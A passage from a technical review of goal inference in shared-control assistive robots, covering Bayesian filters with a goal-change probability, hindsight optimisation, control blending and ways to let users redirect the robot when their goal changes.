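The second method, "memory-based" inference, considers the whole trajectory from the start s to the present position x. It scores each goal by how efficient the path would be if the user went straight to that goal from here:

score(g) = P(g) · exp(−cost(path from s to x) − cost(x to g)) / exp(−cost(s to g))

Jain and Argall used distance as the cost, as earlier systems often did. The path so far then has the same cost for every goal, so it cancels out when the method compares goals. The comparison depends only on how much closer the hand is to each goal now than it was at the start, and the route it took between those two points has no effect. In the two-cup example, with distances in centimetres, the method gives the same odds as the earlier fixed-goal update with β = 1, so the user again needs ten right pushes to undo ten left ones.

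Both methods therefore rate the old cup as more likely than the new one for equally long after a change, but with very different certainty. When users changed goals in Jain and Argall's experiments, memory-based inference often assigned a high probability to the wrong goal, whereas amnesic inference gave no goal a high probability until the hand had nearly reached one.

Gopinath and Argall (2020), in *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots*, tested the filter in a simulation with far more goal changes. A simulated user steered a point through three-dimensional space towards one of three to five goals, with noisy commands that sometimes dropped out. A goal transition came every five to eight steps, in trials that averaged 615 steps. Over 500 trials, the recursive filter identified the right goal 87.43% of the time and memory-based inference 59.15%. If every transition brought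 a new goal, the filter was wrong for less than one step per change on average. Such frequent changes favour a method that forgets quickly, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how the methods would compare for users who change goals once or twice in a task.

Gopinath and Argall also tested their own method, based on a mathematical model of activity in groups of neurons. It adds new evidence to the goal probabilities, whereas the filter multiplies them by it. The probabilities also decay towards a uniform distribution at a rate set by a time constant τ. The method scored 87.46%, practically the same as the filter. At least in this simulation, discounting old evidence at all mattered far more than the way it was done.

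### Delay and false alarms

How fast the filter should forget depends on how reliable the inputs are. Suppose each push in the two-cup example is three times as likely to go towards the cup the user wants as away from it, so a quarter of pushes go the wrong way. This corresponds to a β of about 0.55 in the earlier table. Now suppose the user pushes left ten times and then starts to push right.

| Δ | Belief in the left cup after ten left pushes | After two right pushes | Right pushes needed to favour the right cup | Chance that so many pushes in a row are all stray |
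|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.998% | 99.98% | 11 | 1 in 4.2 million |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 98.4% | 6 | 1 in 4,096 |
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 85.7% | 4 | 1 in 256 |
| 0.05 | 97.4% | 53.9% | 3 | 1 in 64 |
| 0.1 | 94.8% | 36.7% | 2 | 1 in 16 |

If the filter assumes a fixed goal, it takes eleven right pushes for the right cup to become the more likely goal. It takes four with Δ = 0.01 and three with Δ = 0.05. At each prediction step, some of the belief in the left cup moves to the right cup, which limits how certain the filter can become. At Δ = 0.05, belief in the left cup levels off at 97.4%, however many more times the user pushes left.

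The same leak makes the filter easier to mislead. If the user still wants the left cup but makes two stray pushes to the right, the belief at Δ = 0.05 falls from 97.4% to 53.9%. A third stray push makes the right cup the more likely goal. The last column of the table understates the problem because the stray pushes don't have to be consecutive. At Δ = 0.05, two pushes to the right, one to the left and a third to the right are also just enough to make the right cup more likely.

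The confidence measure makes both kinds of error less harmful. At Δ = 0.05, the left cup leads by 62 points after the first push to the right and by 8 after the second, and the right cup leads by 45 after the third. A robot that helps only when the lead is above 30 points would stop pulling left at the second push and start pulling right at the third. If the pushes to the right were stray and stopped after the second, the user would briefly lose some help but would not have to fight the robot.

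The table reflects how the filter weighs two main explanations for a series of right pushes: the user changed goals just before the first, or all of them were stray. The odds of a goal change start at Δ to 1, and each right push multiplies them by 3. A goal change therefore becomes the likelier explanation after roughly log(1/Δ) / log 3 pushes, which gives 6.3, 4.2, 2.7 and 2.1 for the four non-zero values of Δ in the table. Dividing Δ by ten adds about two pushes of delay and makes a misleading run of stray pushes sixteen times rarer. The exact value of Δ matters little as long as it isn't wrong by a factor of a hundred.

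Changing Δ can only trade delay against false alarms. More informative inputs can reduce one without increasing the other. If each push favoured the true goal 9 to 1, a filter with Δ = 0.001 would need four correct pushes to follow a change, the same number as the 3-to-1 filter with Δ = 0.01. But the chance of four stray pushes in a row would be 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 256.

### Choosing the change probability

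Δ is the chance that the goal changes at each update, so the rate of goal changes it implies depends on how often the filter runs. The average time between goal changes is the time between updates divided by Δ. With Δ = 0.1, the user is assumed to change goals every second on average if the filter updates ten times a second, but every ten seconds if it updates once a second. Jain and Argall do not give their update rate, so using their value of Δ may not reproduce the same behaviour.

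Δ can also be calculated from how often the user changes goals. If the user does so about once a minute and the filter updates ten times a second, Δ should be 1/600, or about 0.0017. If the updates come at irregular intervals, Δ should depend on the time t since the last update. When t is short compared with the average time T between goal changes, 1 − e^(−t/T) is a good approximation.

A value as high as 0.1 may work partly because the filter overcounts its evidence. Someone who holds the joystick to the left for a second has made one decision, but a filter that runs ten times a second treats it as ten independent pieces of evidence. A two-second moving average makes the overcounting worse, since successive averages share 19 of their 20 readings. The belief then becomes too certain. A high Δ corrects this by discarding old evidence, and a low β helps by making each reading count for less.

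The two settings should therefore be tuned together, but researchers have tuned only one of them. Jain and Argall chose β by minimising the log-loss on pilot data. Log-loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the filter gave to the true goal, so it penalises confident mistakes heavily. They fixed Δ at 0.1 and left its effect to future work. In his dissertation, *Mathematical Models for Human-Robot Systems in Assistive Robotics* (2019), Jain later fitted β separately for each user, which makes sense when some users have a tremor and others don't, but kept Δ at 0.1 for everyone.

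The same procedure could fit both values if the recordings mark the moment of each goal change. Suitable data exist, since users in Jain and Argall's experiments pressed a button to mark each change. However, they changed goals because the experimenters told them to, so such recordings can show how inputs look around a change but not how often people change their minds at home.

Overestimating Δ can do more harm than good when the user sometimes pushes towards the wrong cup. The earlier bound on misses for users who change goals suggested that overestimating Δ is safer than underestimating it, but that model assumed the user never slipped. With 3-to-1 inputs, suppose the user makes one independent push a second and changes goals once a minute, so that the true Δ is about 0.017. A filter with that value needs four pushes to detect a change, and runs of four or more stray pushes trigger false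 detections once every five or six minutes. With Δ = 0.1, the filter needs only two pushes, but runs of two or more stray pushes trigger false detections nearly three times a minute. Late and false detections both make the robot pull towards the wrong cup. The higher Δ causes more wrong pulls here than it prevents because real changes are much rarer than ordinary pushes.

Smoothing the user's commands also adds delay. When a user completely reverses direction, a two-second average of their commands takes one second to point the other way, regardless of Δ and β. Tuning only Δ may therefore leave most of the delay in place.

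How to handle pauses must be decided separately. When the user gives no input, the likelihood is the same for every goal, so only the prediction step still changes the belief. Gopinath and Argall point out that the belief then drifts to the stationary distribution of the goal-transition model, which further prediction steps leave unchanged. This distribution may favour some goals for no good reason. With a single Δ for all changes, the stationary distribution is uniform, so their objection applies only to models in which some changes are more likely than others.

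The belief can still drift too fast. With two goals and Δ = 0.1, each idle update removes a fifth of the belief's distance from 50%. At ten updates a second, a belief of 95% falls to 55% after a one-second pause. Users of a multi-mode joystick often pause to switch modes, and a robot with these settings would lose track of the goal at every switch. Running the prediction step only when an input arrives prevents this, but it also leaves the belief unchanged when a user stops to think for ten seconds and may have changed their mind. A sensible compromise is to let the belief fade slowly during pauses, with a Δ based on elapsed time.

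### Noise that looks like a change

The example treats stray pushes as independent, but a real slip often lasts for several readings. If a user's hand spasms for half a second, a filter that runs ten times a second receives five wrong readings in a row. If each reading had an independent one-in-four chance of being wrong, the probability of this would be 1 in 1,024, so the filter reasonably infers that the goal has changed.

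*Human Motion Intent Inferencing in Teleoperation Through a SINDy Paradigm* (2025) shows how often ordinary movement can look like a change of goal. SINDy fits simple equations to recorded motion, and the paper's hypothesis is that sudden jumps in the operator's measured movement indicate a goal switch. In a task with only one goal, the method detected about 10.5 jumps on average. A variant that had to discover the goals from the operator's movements registered about 210 goal switches in the same task.

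Some systems use simpler safeguards instead of Δ. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, in which a language model proposes the possible goals, caps the belief in any goal at 95%. With two goals and inputs that favour one of them 3 to 1, the cap behaves much like a small Δ. Two stray pushes towards the other goal lower the belief from 95% to 68%, and a third makes the other goal the favourite.

The capped filter and the filter with Δ are less alike when there are more than two goals. Suppose two cups stand close together on the left and a third on the right. Each push towards the far left cup has relative likelihoods of 3 for that cup, 2 for its neighbour and 1 for the right cup. After ten pushes, the cap holds the far left cup at 95%. Almost all of the remaining 5% belongs to its neighbour, and the right cup has about 0.005%. If the user now wants the right cup, and each push favours it 3 to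 1 over both others, the capped filter needs nine pushes before the right cup becomes the most likely goal. A filter with Δ = 0.05 needs three, because every prediction step gives each goal a minimum share. A cap also leaves the belief unchanged during a pause. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, the language model regularly proposes new goals with new starting weights, which may keep the number of extra pushes small in practice.

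The same system also uses a disagreement threshold. It compares the user's input with the movement it would suggest for each goal, and offers no help if the input points away from all of them. This guards against unlisted goals and wrong help, but it does not detect a change from one listed goal to another. In the two-cup example, a push to the right points away from the left cup but straight at the right one, so it does not trigger the threshold.

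A stricter version would withdraw help whenever the user's input disagrees with the goal currently rated most likely. It would react to a real change at the first push, faster than any filter in the table, but it would also react to every slip. The disagreement would not identify the new goal, so the robot would still need a belief about that goal before it could help again.

### Goal-transition models with more structure

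A single Δ assigns the same probability to a change between any two goals at any time. More detailed models make some changes more probable than others, so they can distinguish some slips and corrections from real changes of goal.

One option is to group goals by object. *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control* (2020) uses a hidden Markov model, the general family that includes the recursive filter. Its hidden states are several ways to grasp each object, and its transition probabilities express how likely the user is to change goals during the task. Such a model can assign a high probability to switching between grasps of the same cup and a low probability to switching cups. A small sideways correction near the handle then changes the robot's belief about the intended grasp but not about the intended cup.

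Another option is to track how far along the user is. *Assisted Teleoperation in Changing Environments with a Mixture of Virtual Guides* (2020) infers both which planned movement the operator is following and the phase within it, each with its own transition probabilities. The operator can stop or go backwards along the same plan. Pulling back from the left cup is evidence for the right one if the filter tracks only the two cups, but in a model with phases it may just mean that the user is backing off for a second attempt.

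The chance of a change can also depend on the state of the world. People have more reason to drop a goal when the cup falls over or turns out to be empty. A robot could use a Δ of 0.001 during an ordinary reach and raise it to 0.5 for one update when its camera detects the left cup tipping over. With two goals, this resets the belief in each to 50%, so a single right push then puts the right cup ahead instead of the six the filter would otherwise have needed. The robot would be as resistant to slips as before during an ordinary reach. Designers would need to know which events make people more likely to change goals, and by how much, but few experiments have collected that data.

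The general goal-transition function in *NOPA* covers all these cases and more, because it lets the next goal depend on the helper's action as well as the state. For example, it could describe a cook who gives up on soup after the helper puts the pot away. However, the system built in the paper does not use this function.

*NOPA* is a helper that watches another agent set a table or load a dishwasher in a simulated home and works out how to speed up the job. There are five types of task and 661 possible goals, such as three plates and three forks on the kitchen table. The helper keeps 20 guesses at a time, each with a goal and a predicted plan for the other agent's next 15 steps. It drops a guess when the other agent does something outside that guess's plan. When no guesses remain, or after 15 steps, a neural network proposes 20 new ones.

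This procedure would partly cope with a goal change, because the old guesses would fail and new ones would replace them within 15 steps, with no belief carried over. However, the neural network bases its proposals on the difference between the home's initial and current states. If the agent puts two plates on the table and then decides to stock the fridge instead, the plates still count as evidence for setting the table. Unlike the Boltzmann user model, the procedure also assigns no probability to user error. One action outside the predicted plan removes a guess until the next round of proposals, although other guesses may have the same goal with different plans. Each episode in the experiments had a single goal throughout, including those in which ten people replaced the simulated agent, so how well the helper would follow a change is unknown.

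All these models, except the batches in *NOPA*, share the hidden Markov model's assumption that the chance of leaving a goal does not depend on how long the user has had it. With Δ = 0.01 and ten updates a second, a goal lasts ten seconds on average, but about 10% of goals last no more than one second, 13% last longer than twenty, and the most likely duration is one update. Real users are probably less erratic. Someone who has just turned from the left cup to the right one is unlikely to turn back a fifth of a second later.

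A hidden semi-Markov model drops this assumption by letting Δ depend on the time since the last change. The filter then needs a probability for every combination of goal and elapsed time. With four goals and a memory of 100 updates, that is 400 probabilities, which a computer can handle easily. Letting Δ vary would help mainly just after a change, when the filter could treat a sudden push back towards the old goal as a slip. It would help little if a user made a stray push after pursuing the same goal for ten seconds, because by then a real change is plausible again. The phases in the virtual-guides model offer part of this benefit because they record progress through a movement, which is related to time.

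### Transition terms in recent systems

Jain and Argall's filter has been available since 2018, but newer systems often leave out its prediction step. Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, infer which of six items in a container an operator wants to pick up. They use the operator's joystick commands and gaze, and update the belief as follows:

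b_t(g) = α · b_{t−1}(g) + (1 − α) · b_{t−1}(g) · P(motion | g) · P(gaze | g)

The smoothing factor α is 0.2. The formula is a fixed-goal filter with weakened evidence. Although it keeps a share of the old belief, b_{t−1}(g) multiplies both terms, so a goal with almost no probability recovers only slowly, as new evidence accumulates. If the two likelihoods together peak at 1, a single update can favour one goal over another by at most 5 to 1. This protects well against one bad reading, but after ten such updates the odds are nearly 10 million to one, and it takes ten equally strong updates in the other direction to bring them back to even. Replacing the old belief in the first term with a uniform distribution would make it work as a transition term, which would allow for a change of goal.

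Genua and colleagues describe their controller as responsive to changes in the operator's intent, but their experiment did not test this. Twenty participants picked up three items in a prescribed order, and the results include no trials in which someone switched items partway. The controller did well at this task, reaching 90% confidence in an item after 2.6 seconds on average, and a pick took 4.4 seconds. Gaze may help with goal changes, because people often look at an object before they reach for it. However, a filter that assumes a fixed goal would weigh the first glances at the new item against all of the operator's earlier actions.

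Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, jointly train how the system infers the goal and how much it helps. The belief in each goal is its starting probability multiplied by the likelihoods of all inputs so far, again with no transition term. On 194 recorded cursor movements, each with one known goal, the method identified the goal correctly 74.6% of the time after a quarter of the path and 98.7% after three quarters. Leaving out Δ appears to do no harm when the goal is fixed.

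The system also smooths the goal probabilities over time, with a decay rate of 0.85. The smoothing applies only to the filter's result, so old inputs keep their full weight in the product. If the old average has a weight of 0.85 at each update, the smoothed belief takes five more updates to favour a new goal after the underlying belief has fully switched to it. In the robot-arm simulation used to test the system, the hidden target bin was drawn at the start of each episode and never changed, so this delay could not appear in the results.

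*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* uses the term "transition model" for the language model that proposes new lists of goals. Between proposals, the weights follow the fixed-goal rule with the 95% cap, and the method assigns no probability to a switch from one listed goal to another. Adding that probability would take one more line of arithmetic per goal, but the engineers would have to retune β, because it was chosen for a filter that keeps all the evidence and the new filter would not.

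## Choosing how to help when the goal may change

A filter estimates what the user wants, but it doesn't determine how the robot should move its arm. If the filter gives a 75% chance that the user wants the left of two cups, the robot could move toward that cup at full speed, wait for more pushes from the user, or make a movement that suits both cups. The right choice depends partly on how hard the help is to undo if the user changes goals.

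### Predict, then blend

The simplest approach is to pick the most likely goal, work out a command that would reach it, and average that command with the user's. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, treat this as a general framework for assistance:

a = (1 − α) · u + α · r

Here u is the user's command, r is the robot's command for the most likely goal, and α is the robot's share of control. Dragan and Srinivasa concluded from a user study that α should depend on context, including how confident the robot is in itself and in the user.

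Jain and Argall's robot set α by the lead of the most likely goal over the runner-up:

- Up to a lead of 30 points, α is 0 and the user steers alone.
- Between 30 and 90 points, α rises in a straight line from 0 to 0.7.
- Above 90 points, α stays at 0.7.

The ceiling guarantees the user 30% of the control, but the robot can still determine which way the hand moves. If the user pushes right and the robot pulls left equally hard, the hand moves left whenever α, the robot's share of control, is above 0.5. α reaches that level at a lead of about 73 points.

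How long this lasts after a goal change depends on the filter. Suppose again that each push is three times as likely to go towards the cup the user wants as away from it. The user has pushed left ten times and now pushes right. The robot's own command is always 1 cm towards the cup it rates most likely.

| Push to the right | Hand movement with Δ = 0.05 | Hand movement with a fixed-goal filter |
|---|---|---|
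| 1st | 0.26 cm right | 0.4 cm left |
| 2nd | 1 cm right | 0.4 cm left |
| 3rd | 1 cm right | 0.4 cm left |
| 8th | 1 cm right | 0.17 cm left |
| 9th | 1 cm right | 0.53 cm right |

With the fixed-goal filter, the hand ends up 3 cm closer to the left cup after the user pushes right eight times. With Δ = 0.05, the hand moves rightward from the first push.

Gopinath and Argall also capped α at 0.7, but based it on the probability of the most likely goal. Help began at a probability of 1.2/n, where n is the number of goals, and reached the cap at 1.4/n. With the five objects in their reaching task, these thresholds are 24% and 28%. The robot could therefore supply 70% of the command for a goal it estimated was probably wrong. Such low thresholds bring help early, but a few stray pushes can then send strong help towards the wrong object.

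### Hindsight optimisation

A robot that must identify one goal before it helps may have to wait a long time when the table is crowded. In Javdani and colleagues' method, the robot instead chooses the action that is best on average over all the goals, weighting each goal by its estimated probability.

In principle, the robot should minimise the cost of its next action plus the expected cost of everything that follows. The second part is the hard one, because it depends on every belief the robot might hold later. Hindsight optimisation removes the difficulty by pretending that the robot will learn the goal right after its next action. From then on, each goal g is an ordinary MDP with a known cost V_g(x′) of finishing from the next state x′. The rule becomes:

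a* = the action a that minimises Σ b(g) · [C_g(x, a, u) + V_g(x′)]

C_g is the immediate cost of the action if the goal is g, and b(g) is the belief in that goal.

To see how this helps with several goals at once, move the hand back so that it starts 30 cm in front of the midpoint between the two cups. Take the cost to be the remaining distance, and compare three possible movements of 1 cm:

| Movement | Closer to the left cup | Closer to the right cup | Average gain at 50/50 | Average gain at 80/20 for the left cup |
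|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 0.83 cm | 0.83 cm | 0.83 cm | 0.83 cm |
| Straight at the left cup | 1 cm | 0.38 cm | 0.69 cm | 0.88 cm |
| Sideways to the left | 0.55 cm | −0.55 cm | 0 cm | 0.33 cm |

At 50/50, the best movement is straight ahead, whereas Jain and Argall's rule would give no help. At 80/20, the best direction is 22 degrees left of straight ahead, while the left cup itself is at 34 degrees. The robot makes progress and stays fairly well placed to reach the right cup, so a goal change at this stage sets it back only slightly.

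This advantage disappears when the hand is midway between the cups. The average gain from moving left is then b − (1 − b), where b is the robot's belief that the user wants the left cup and 1 − b is its belief that the user wants the right. Help therefore grows in proportion to the robot's confidence, and the method behaves much like blending.

Assuming that the goal will soon be known also means that the robot never acts to discover it. Javdani and colleagues consider this acceptable because users give input constantly anyway and would probably find repeated probing frustrating. In their experiments, they simplified further by calculating V_g as if the robot would finish the task without more user input. This makes V_g easy to compute and independent of the user model, but it ignores the possibility that the user will intervene later because they want something else.

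### Faster help that users did not always prefer

In a 2015 study by Javdani and colleagues, people steered a robot arm to grasp objects, once with hindsight optimisation and once with predict-then-blend. They finished significantly faster with hindsight optimisation and used less joystick input. Yet they tended to prefer predict-then-blend, the simpler method, and explained that they were weighing control against speed. This surprised the researchers, because earlier work had found that users' satisfaction depended strongly on how fast they finished, even when they had less control.

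The 2017 version of the work added a feeding task and a teaming task, in which a person and a robot each handle part of a shared job. Hindsight optimisation again reached goals faster and with less input than methods that first predict one goal and then act on it. It also reduced people's idle time and the number of collisions between person and robot.

Later work supports the users' concern about control. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) found in a study with 24 people that more robot autonomy weakened their sense of control over what happened. But too little help leaves users with a high workload, according to the review *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025).

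People may object more to help that works against them than to the amount of help. In the user study of *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, eleven of twelve participants preferred the system that proposes goals with a language model, and one preferred to steer without help. Participants found the preferred system about as intuitive as direct control. They complained that one rival system "often resisted their inputs" and that another kept interrupting because it had predicted the wrong goal. A user who changes goals is likely to meet both problems at once, because the robot's outdated prediction makes it resist their inputs.

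### Averaging costs or picking one goal

A robot can also account for several possible goals by picking one at random, weighted by each goal's estimated probability, and acting as if that goal were certain. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) compared this method with hindsight optimisation in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*. Their assistant, CLIPS, infers a user's goal from actions and spoken requests, using a language model to estimate how well each request fits each possible plan.

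They tested it with simulated users on 30 puzzles, in which the user needs keys to open doors on the way to one of four gems, and on 25 household problems such as laying a table. The results table gives the share of the assistant's choices that were optimal, the length of the whole plan and the user's effort, relative to hindsight optimisation.

| Problems | How CLIPS chose its help | Optimal choices | Plan length | User's effort |
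|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and doors | Hindsight optimisation | 97% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Keys and doors | One goal drawn at random | 91% | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| Household | Hindsight optimisation | 87% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Household | One goal drawn at random | 59% | 1.22 | 1.33 |

One puzzle shows where the difference comes from. The user asks the robot to unlock a red door, but there are two. The first is on the quickest route to the blue gem, the most likely goal, but opening it would put the green gem out of reach. The second leads to both gems. Hindsight optimisation opens the second door, whereas the random method opens the first 66% of the time.

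The random method did better than hindsight optimisation in only one puzzle, where CLIPS had inferred the wrong goal. Hindsight optimisation acted as if that goal were certain, while the random method sometimes picked the right one. The robot has a similar problem just after a goal change, when most of its belief is still on the old goal. But acting at random would be a poor remedy, because it would make the robot less helpful during the much longer periods when its belief is right.

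Updating the belief during the task made a bigger difference. In the results above, the assistant stopped learning once it had heard the request. Under this restriction, a version that relied on actions alone made optimal choices 43% of the time in the puzzles, compared with 88% when it kept updating. The user's goal never changed in these problems, so the improvement came only from better knowledge of a fixed goal. But with continual updating, the assistant and the simulated user got stuck in a loop in one household problem.

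### When committing to a goal pays

Even a correct belief about the present goal can lead to the wrong action if the robot ignores later changes. Suppose the robot can turn its gripper early to fit cup A. This commitment saves 1 step if A remains the goal, but costs 4 steps if the user changes to cup B. If p is the chance of a change, the expected saving is

(1 − p) · 1 − p · 4 = 1 − 5p

Committing is therefore better only if the chance of a change is below 1 in 5. A robot that is certain of A and evaluates actions as if the goal were fixed implicitly sets p to zero, so it always commits.

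The chance that the user will change goals depends on how much of the task is left. If the probability of a change is Δ per step, the chance of at least one change in k steps is 1 − (1 − Δ)^k. This stays below 1 in 5 for up to 22 steps at Δ = 0.01, but for only up to 4 steps at Δ = 0.05. If users change goals at the higher rate, the robot should wait until the hand is nearly at the cup before adjusting the gripper.

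Doubt about the present goal adds to the risk of committing. Suppose the robot is 90% sure that the user now wants cup A, and there is a 15% chance that the user will switch to the other cup before the end. Committing would still be justified if only one of these risks were present. Together they leave a 78% chance that the user will finally want A (0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15), which is just below the 80% needed.

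To take later changes into account, the robot has to calculate its costs differently. With a fixed goal, the cost of finishing from state x is

V_g(x) = min over a of [C_g(x, a) + V_g(x′)]

With goal transitions, it becomes

V_g(x) = min over a of [C_g(x, a) + Σ P(g′ | g) · V_g′(x′)]

The sum runs over all goals g′ that the user might have at the next step. The costs for different goals now depend on each other, so the robot has to solve for all of them together. It can no longer treat each goal as a separate MDP or use the distance to each cup as a shortcut.

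Adding Δ to the filter does not replace this. The filter's prediction step can account for a goal change at the next step, but the fixed-goal costs are still calculated as if the goal will not change after that. At Δ = 0.01, the goal has a 1% chance of changing in the next step and an 18% chance of changing at least once in the next twenty.

The new equation assumes that the robot notices every change of goal immediately, because hindsight optimisation still treats the goal as known after each step. In the two-cup example, the filter needs about three pushes to favour the new cup, and the robot may pull the wrong way in the meantime. The equation leaves out this risk, so it makes commitment look safer than it is.

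It also needs a realistic Δ. A Δ that is far too high can produce absurd behaviour in planning, even if it works well in a filter. Suppose the hand is 1 cm from the right cup and 39 cm from the left one, the user now wants the left cup, and Δ is 0.05 per step of 1 cm. At that rate, the user will switch to the right cup after 20 steps on average, with an 86% chance of switching before the hand could reach the left cup. A robot that only minimises the number of steps would therefore wait beside the right cup until the user switched. A penalty for departing from the joystick command, which Javdani and colleagues include in their model, would discourage this. A better safeguard is to estimate the planning Δ from how often people change goals in practice, and to tune the filter's Δ separately.

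### Keeping the user able to redirect the robot

Since the robot will sometimes be wrong about the goal, the user needs a way to overrule it. One way is to limit the robot's share of the control. Suppose the robot pulls as hard as the user pushes, and a quarter of the user's pushes go the wrong way. The user's average progress per push is then as follows, with negative numbers meaning that the hand moves away from the cup they want:

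| Robot's share α | Robot helps towards the right goal | Robot still pulls towards the old goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 cm | 0.50 cm |
| 0.2 | 0.60 cm | 0.20 cm |
| 0.33 | 0.67 cm | 0 cm |
| 0.5 | 0.75 cm | −0.25 cm |
| 0.7 | 0.85 cm | −0.55 cm |

If the robot has less than a third of the control, even this error-prone user makes progress towards the new cup before the robot notices the change. But a smaller share also means the robot protects less against the user's slips. Giving the robot more control loses three times as much progress when it is wrong as it gains when it is right. On average, the robot's help therefore increases progress only if the robot is right more than 75% of the time, which is also how often a single push from this user is right.

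The robot could also hand back control as soon as it and the user disagree, but then every slip by the user would take full effect. In this example, average progress towards an unchanged goal would fall to 0.50 cm per push, the same as with no help. With a real arm, some of the benefit would remain, because the robot could still rotate the gripper or adjust its height while the user steered sideways.

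The robot can also give the user more control where a choice is likely, before any disagreement arises. Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice (2021), in *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies*, trained a system to do this at decision points, such as a choice between two goals or two ways around an obstacle. The system detects these points when its own options lead in clearly different directions. This suits a user who changes their mind while both cups are still plausible goals. It would help less if the hand were already beside the left cup and the robot found only one sensible way to continue.

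The most direct solution is to let users set α themselves, which the system in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* allows at any point in a task. A user who changes goals can then reduce the help without waiting for the robot to infer the new goal, but needs a spare control. On a sip-and-puff device, the user would have one more command to produce and could get it wrong.

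### Joystick mappings that leave a way out

Limiting α is not enough if none of the user's inputs can move the robot's hand towards the new goal. This can happen when the robot changes what the joystick does during the task. In *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions*, Jeon, Losey and Sadigh (2020) trained a neural network to turn simple joystick inputs into whole-arm movements that depend on the robot's belief about the goal. While the robot is uncertain, moving the joystick left or right selects a cup. Once it is confident, the same inputs adjust the angle of the grasp.

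The user's movement is then blended with the robot's own, which is a weighted average of the paths to all goals:

r = Σ b(g) · (g − x)

Here g and x are the positions of the goal and the hand. In the two-cup example, if the robot were 80% sure that the user wanted the left cup and the user gave no further input, the hand would stop 8 cm short of that cup. The robot moves closer only as it becomes more certain, so a user who changes goals early has less distance to make up. With the plain distance cost used earlier, hindsight optimisation would move the hand all the way to the left cup, though more slowly at 80% than at full confidence.

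Jeon and colleagues proved a condition under which the hand gets closer to the user's goal g*, for equal shares of control:

b(g*) · e > σ_h + (1 − b(g*)) · σ_r

Suppose the largest movement the user can command is 5 cm and the distance to the farthest other goal is at most 40 cm. If the robot assigns a 95% probability to the right goal, the hand is guaranteed to get within about 7 cm of it, whatever the user does. At 70%, the guaranteed distance is 24 cm.

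After a goal change, the belief in the new goal may be only 5%. The guaranteed distance then grows to more than 8 metres, which is too large to be useful. The hand tends to stay near the old goal, and the user can move it away only if the joystick still allows a large enough movement in the right direction.

Jeon and colleagues therefore changed how they train the network. Normally, training only reduces the error e_a between the network's movements and those in a set of demonstrations. They added a term that rewards variety:

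L = ‖e_a‖² + λ · Σ p(g) · log p(g)

Here p(g) is the share of possible joystick inputs that would move the hand towards goal g. If every input leads to the left cup, the second term is zero. If half the inputs lead to each cup, the term is at its lowest, so training favours mappings that let the user reach either cup. Designers use λ to set how much accuracy to give up for this. On a joystick with a single axis, any input reserved for changing goals cannot be used to adjust the grasp.

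They tested the idea with simulated users who could only press left or right to reach one of two coffee cups. The users headed for the wrong cup for three, six or nine time steps, then tried to reach the other one. They were able to switch when the extra term was included. Without it, the later they tried to switch, the more likely they were to stay stuck at the first cup. These users acted almost perfectly after the change, so the test shows that the mapping makes switching possible, but not how easily a real person could do it.

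Ten students then used the system on a real arm to prepare food. In one task they stabbed a marshmallow, scooped it through icing and dipped it in rice, with each step at a different plate. They were faster with the learned mapping and shared autonomy together than with either alone or with neither. But they moved between plates in a prescribed order, so the study did not test sudden changes of mind.

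### Help that makes the goal clearer

A robot that quickly recognises a goal change needs fewer of these safeguards, and it can recognise a change sooner by getting more informative inputs from the user. If the goals are a cup on the left and a cup on the right, a sideways push is strong evidence of which one the user wants, while a push straight ahead may fit both goals equally well.

Gopinath and Argall used this for devices that control only a few of the arm's movements at a time. When the user presses a button, their algorithm simulates a movement in both directions along each axis and calculates how the belief would change. It scores each axis by how high the top probability would be, how far apart the goals' probabilities would be, and how strongly longer movements would separate them. It then switches to the control mode with the best total score, and the user continues steering.

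In a test with eight people, this feature significantly reduced button presses on a head array, a set of three switches that the user operates by moving their head. With a joystick, people switched modes manually less often, but the extra requests cancelled out the gain. Tasks took about as long with the feature as without it, and the success rate was 92.5%, compared with 97.9%. Most requests came early in a task. For the feature to help with a goal change, users would have to remember to press the button again when they changed their minds, or the robot would have to detect that its estimate of the goal had become doubtful.

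In *Information Theoretic Intent Disambiguation via Contextual Nudges for Assistive Shared Control*, Gopinath, Thompson and Argall have the user and robot take turns. If the robot is unsure of the user's goal at the start of its turn, it moves to a nearby position, or switches to a mode, in which the user's next input should reveal the most about that goal. Otherwise, it moves towards the most likely goal.

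The robot measures expected information in bits, using a formula that allows for goal transitions, which matters once the robot is confident about the goal. If inputs favour the true goal 3 to 1, a push carries 0.19 bits at a belief of 50/50. After ten left pushes, another push still carries about 0.05 bits if Δ is 0.05, but practically none if the robot assumes the goal is fixed. A fixed-goal robot therefore expects to learn almost nothing from new evidence, even though the user may have changed their mind.

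Nine people tried the system with a sip-and-puff device and a simulated robot, in 432 trials with three or four goals. In half the trials, for comparison, the robot spent its turns moving towards the most likely goal instead of making informative movements. With informative movements, people switched modes less often, finished sooner and spent a smaller share of the time steering. Their workload ratings did not differ significantly, but they felt that the robot helped them more to reach the goal in the comparison trials.

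The turn-taking would be awkward for a user who changes goals. Once the user has begun to steer, a pause of about two seconds gives the robot the turn, and the user cannot interrupt it until it has finished. If the user stops to reconsider, the robot could therefore set off towards the old goal. Its moves are short, which limits the damage, but a stop button would be a simple improvement.

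## Multi-step tasks and which past actions still count

When the user in the two-cup example turns from the left cup to the right one, every earlier push is evidence for the wrong goal, so the filter can let all of it fade. In cooking and assembly, goals often share steps. Someone who gets out tomatoes for a salad and then decides on a stew has already begun the stew. Three simplified recipes show the difficulty:

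| Recipe | Steps |
|---|---|
| Salad | Tomatoes, oil, lettuce |
| Pasta | Tomatoes, oil, boiling water, pasta |
| Stew | Tomatoes, boiling water, carrots |

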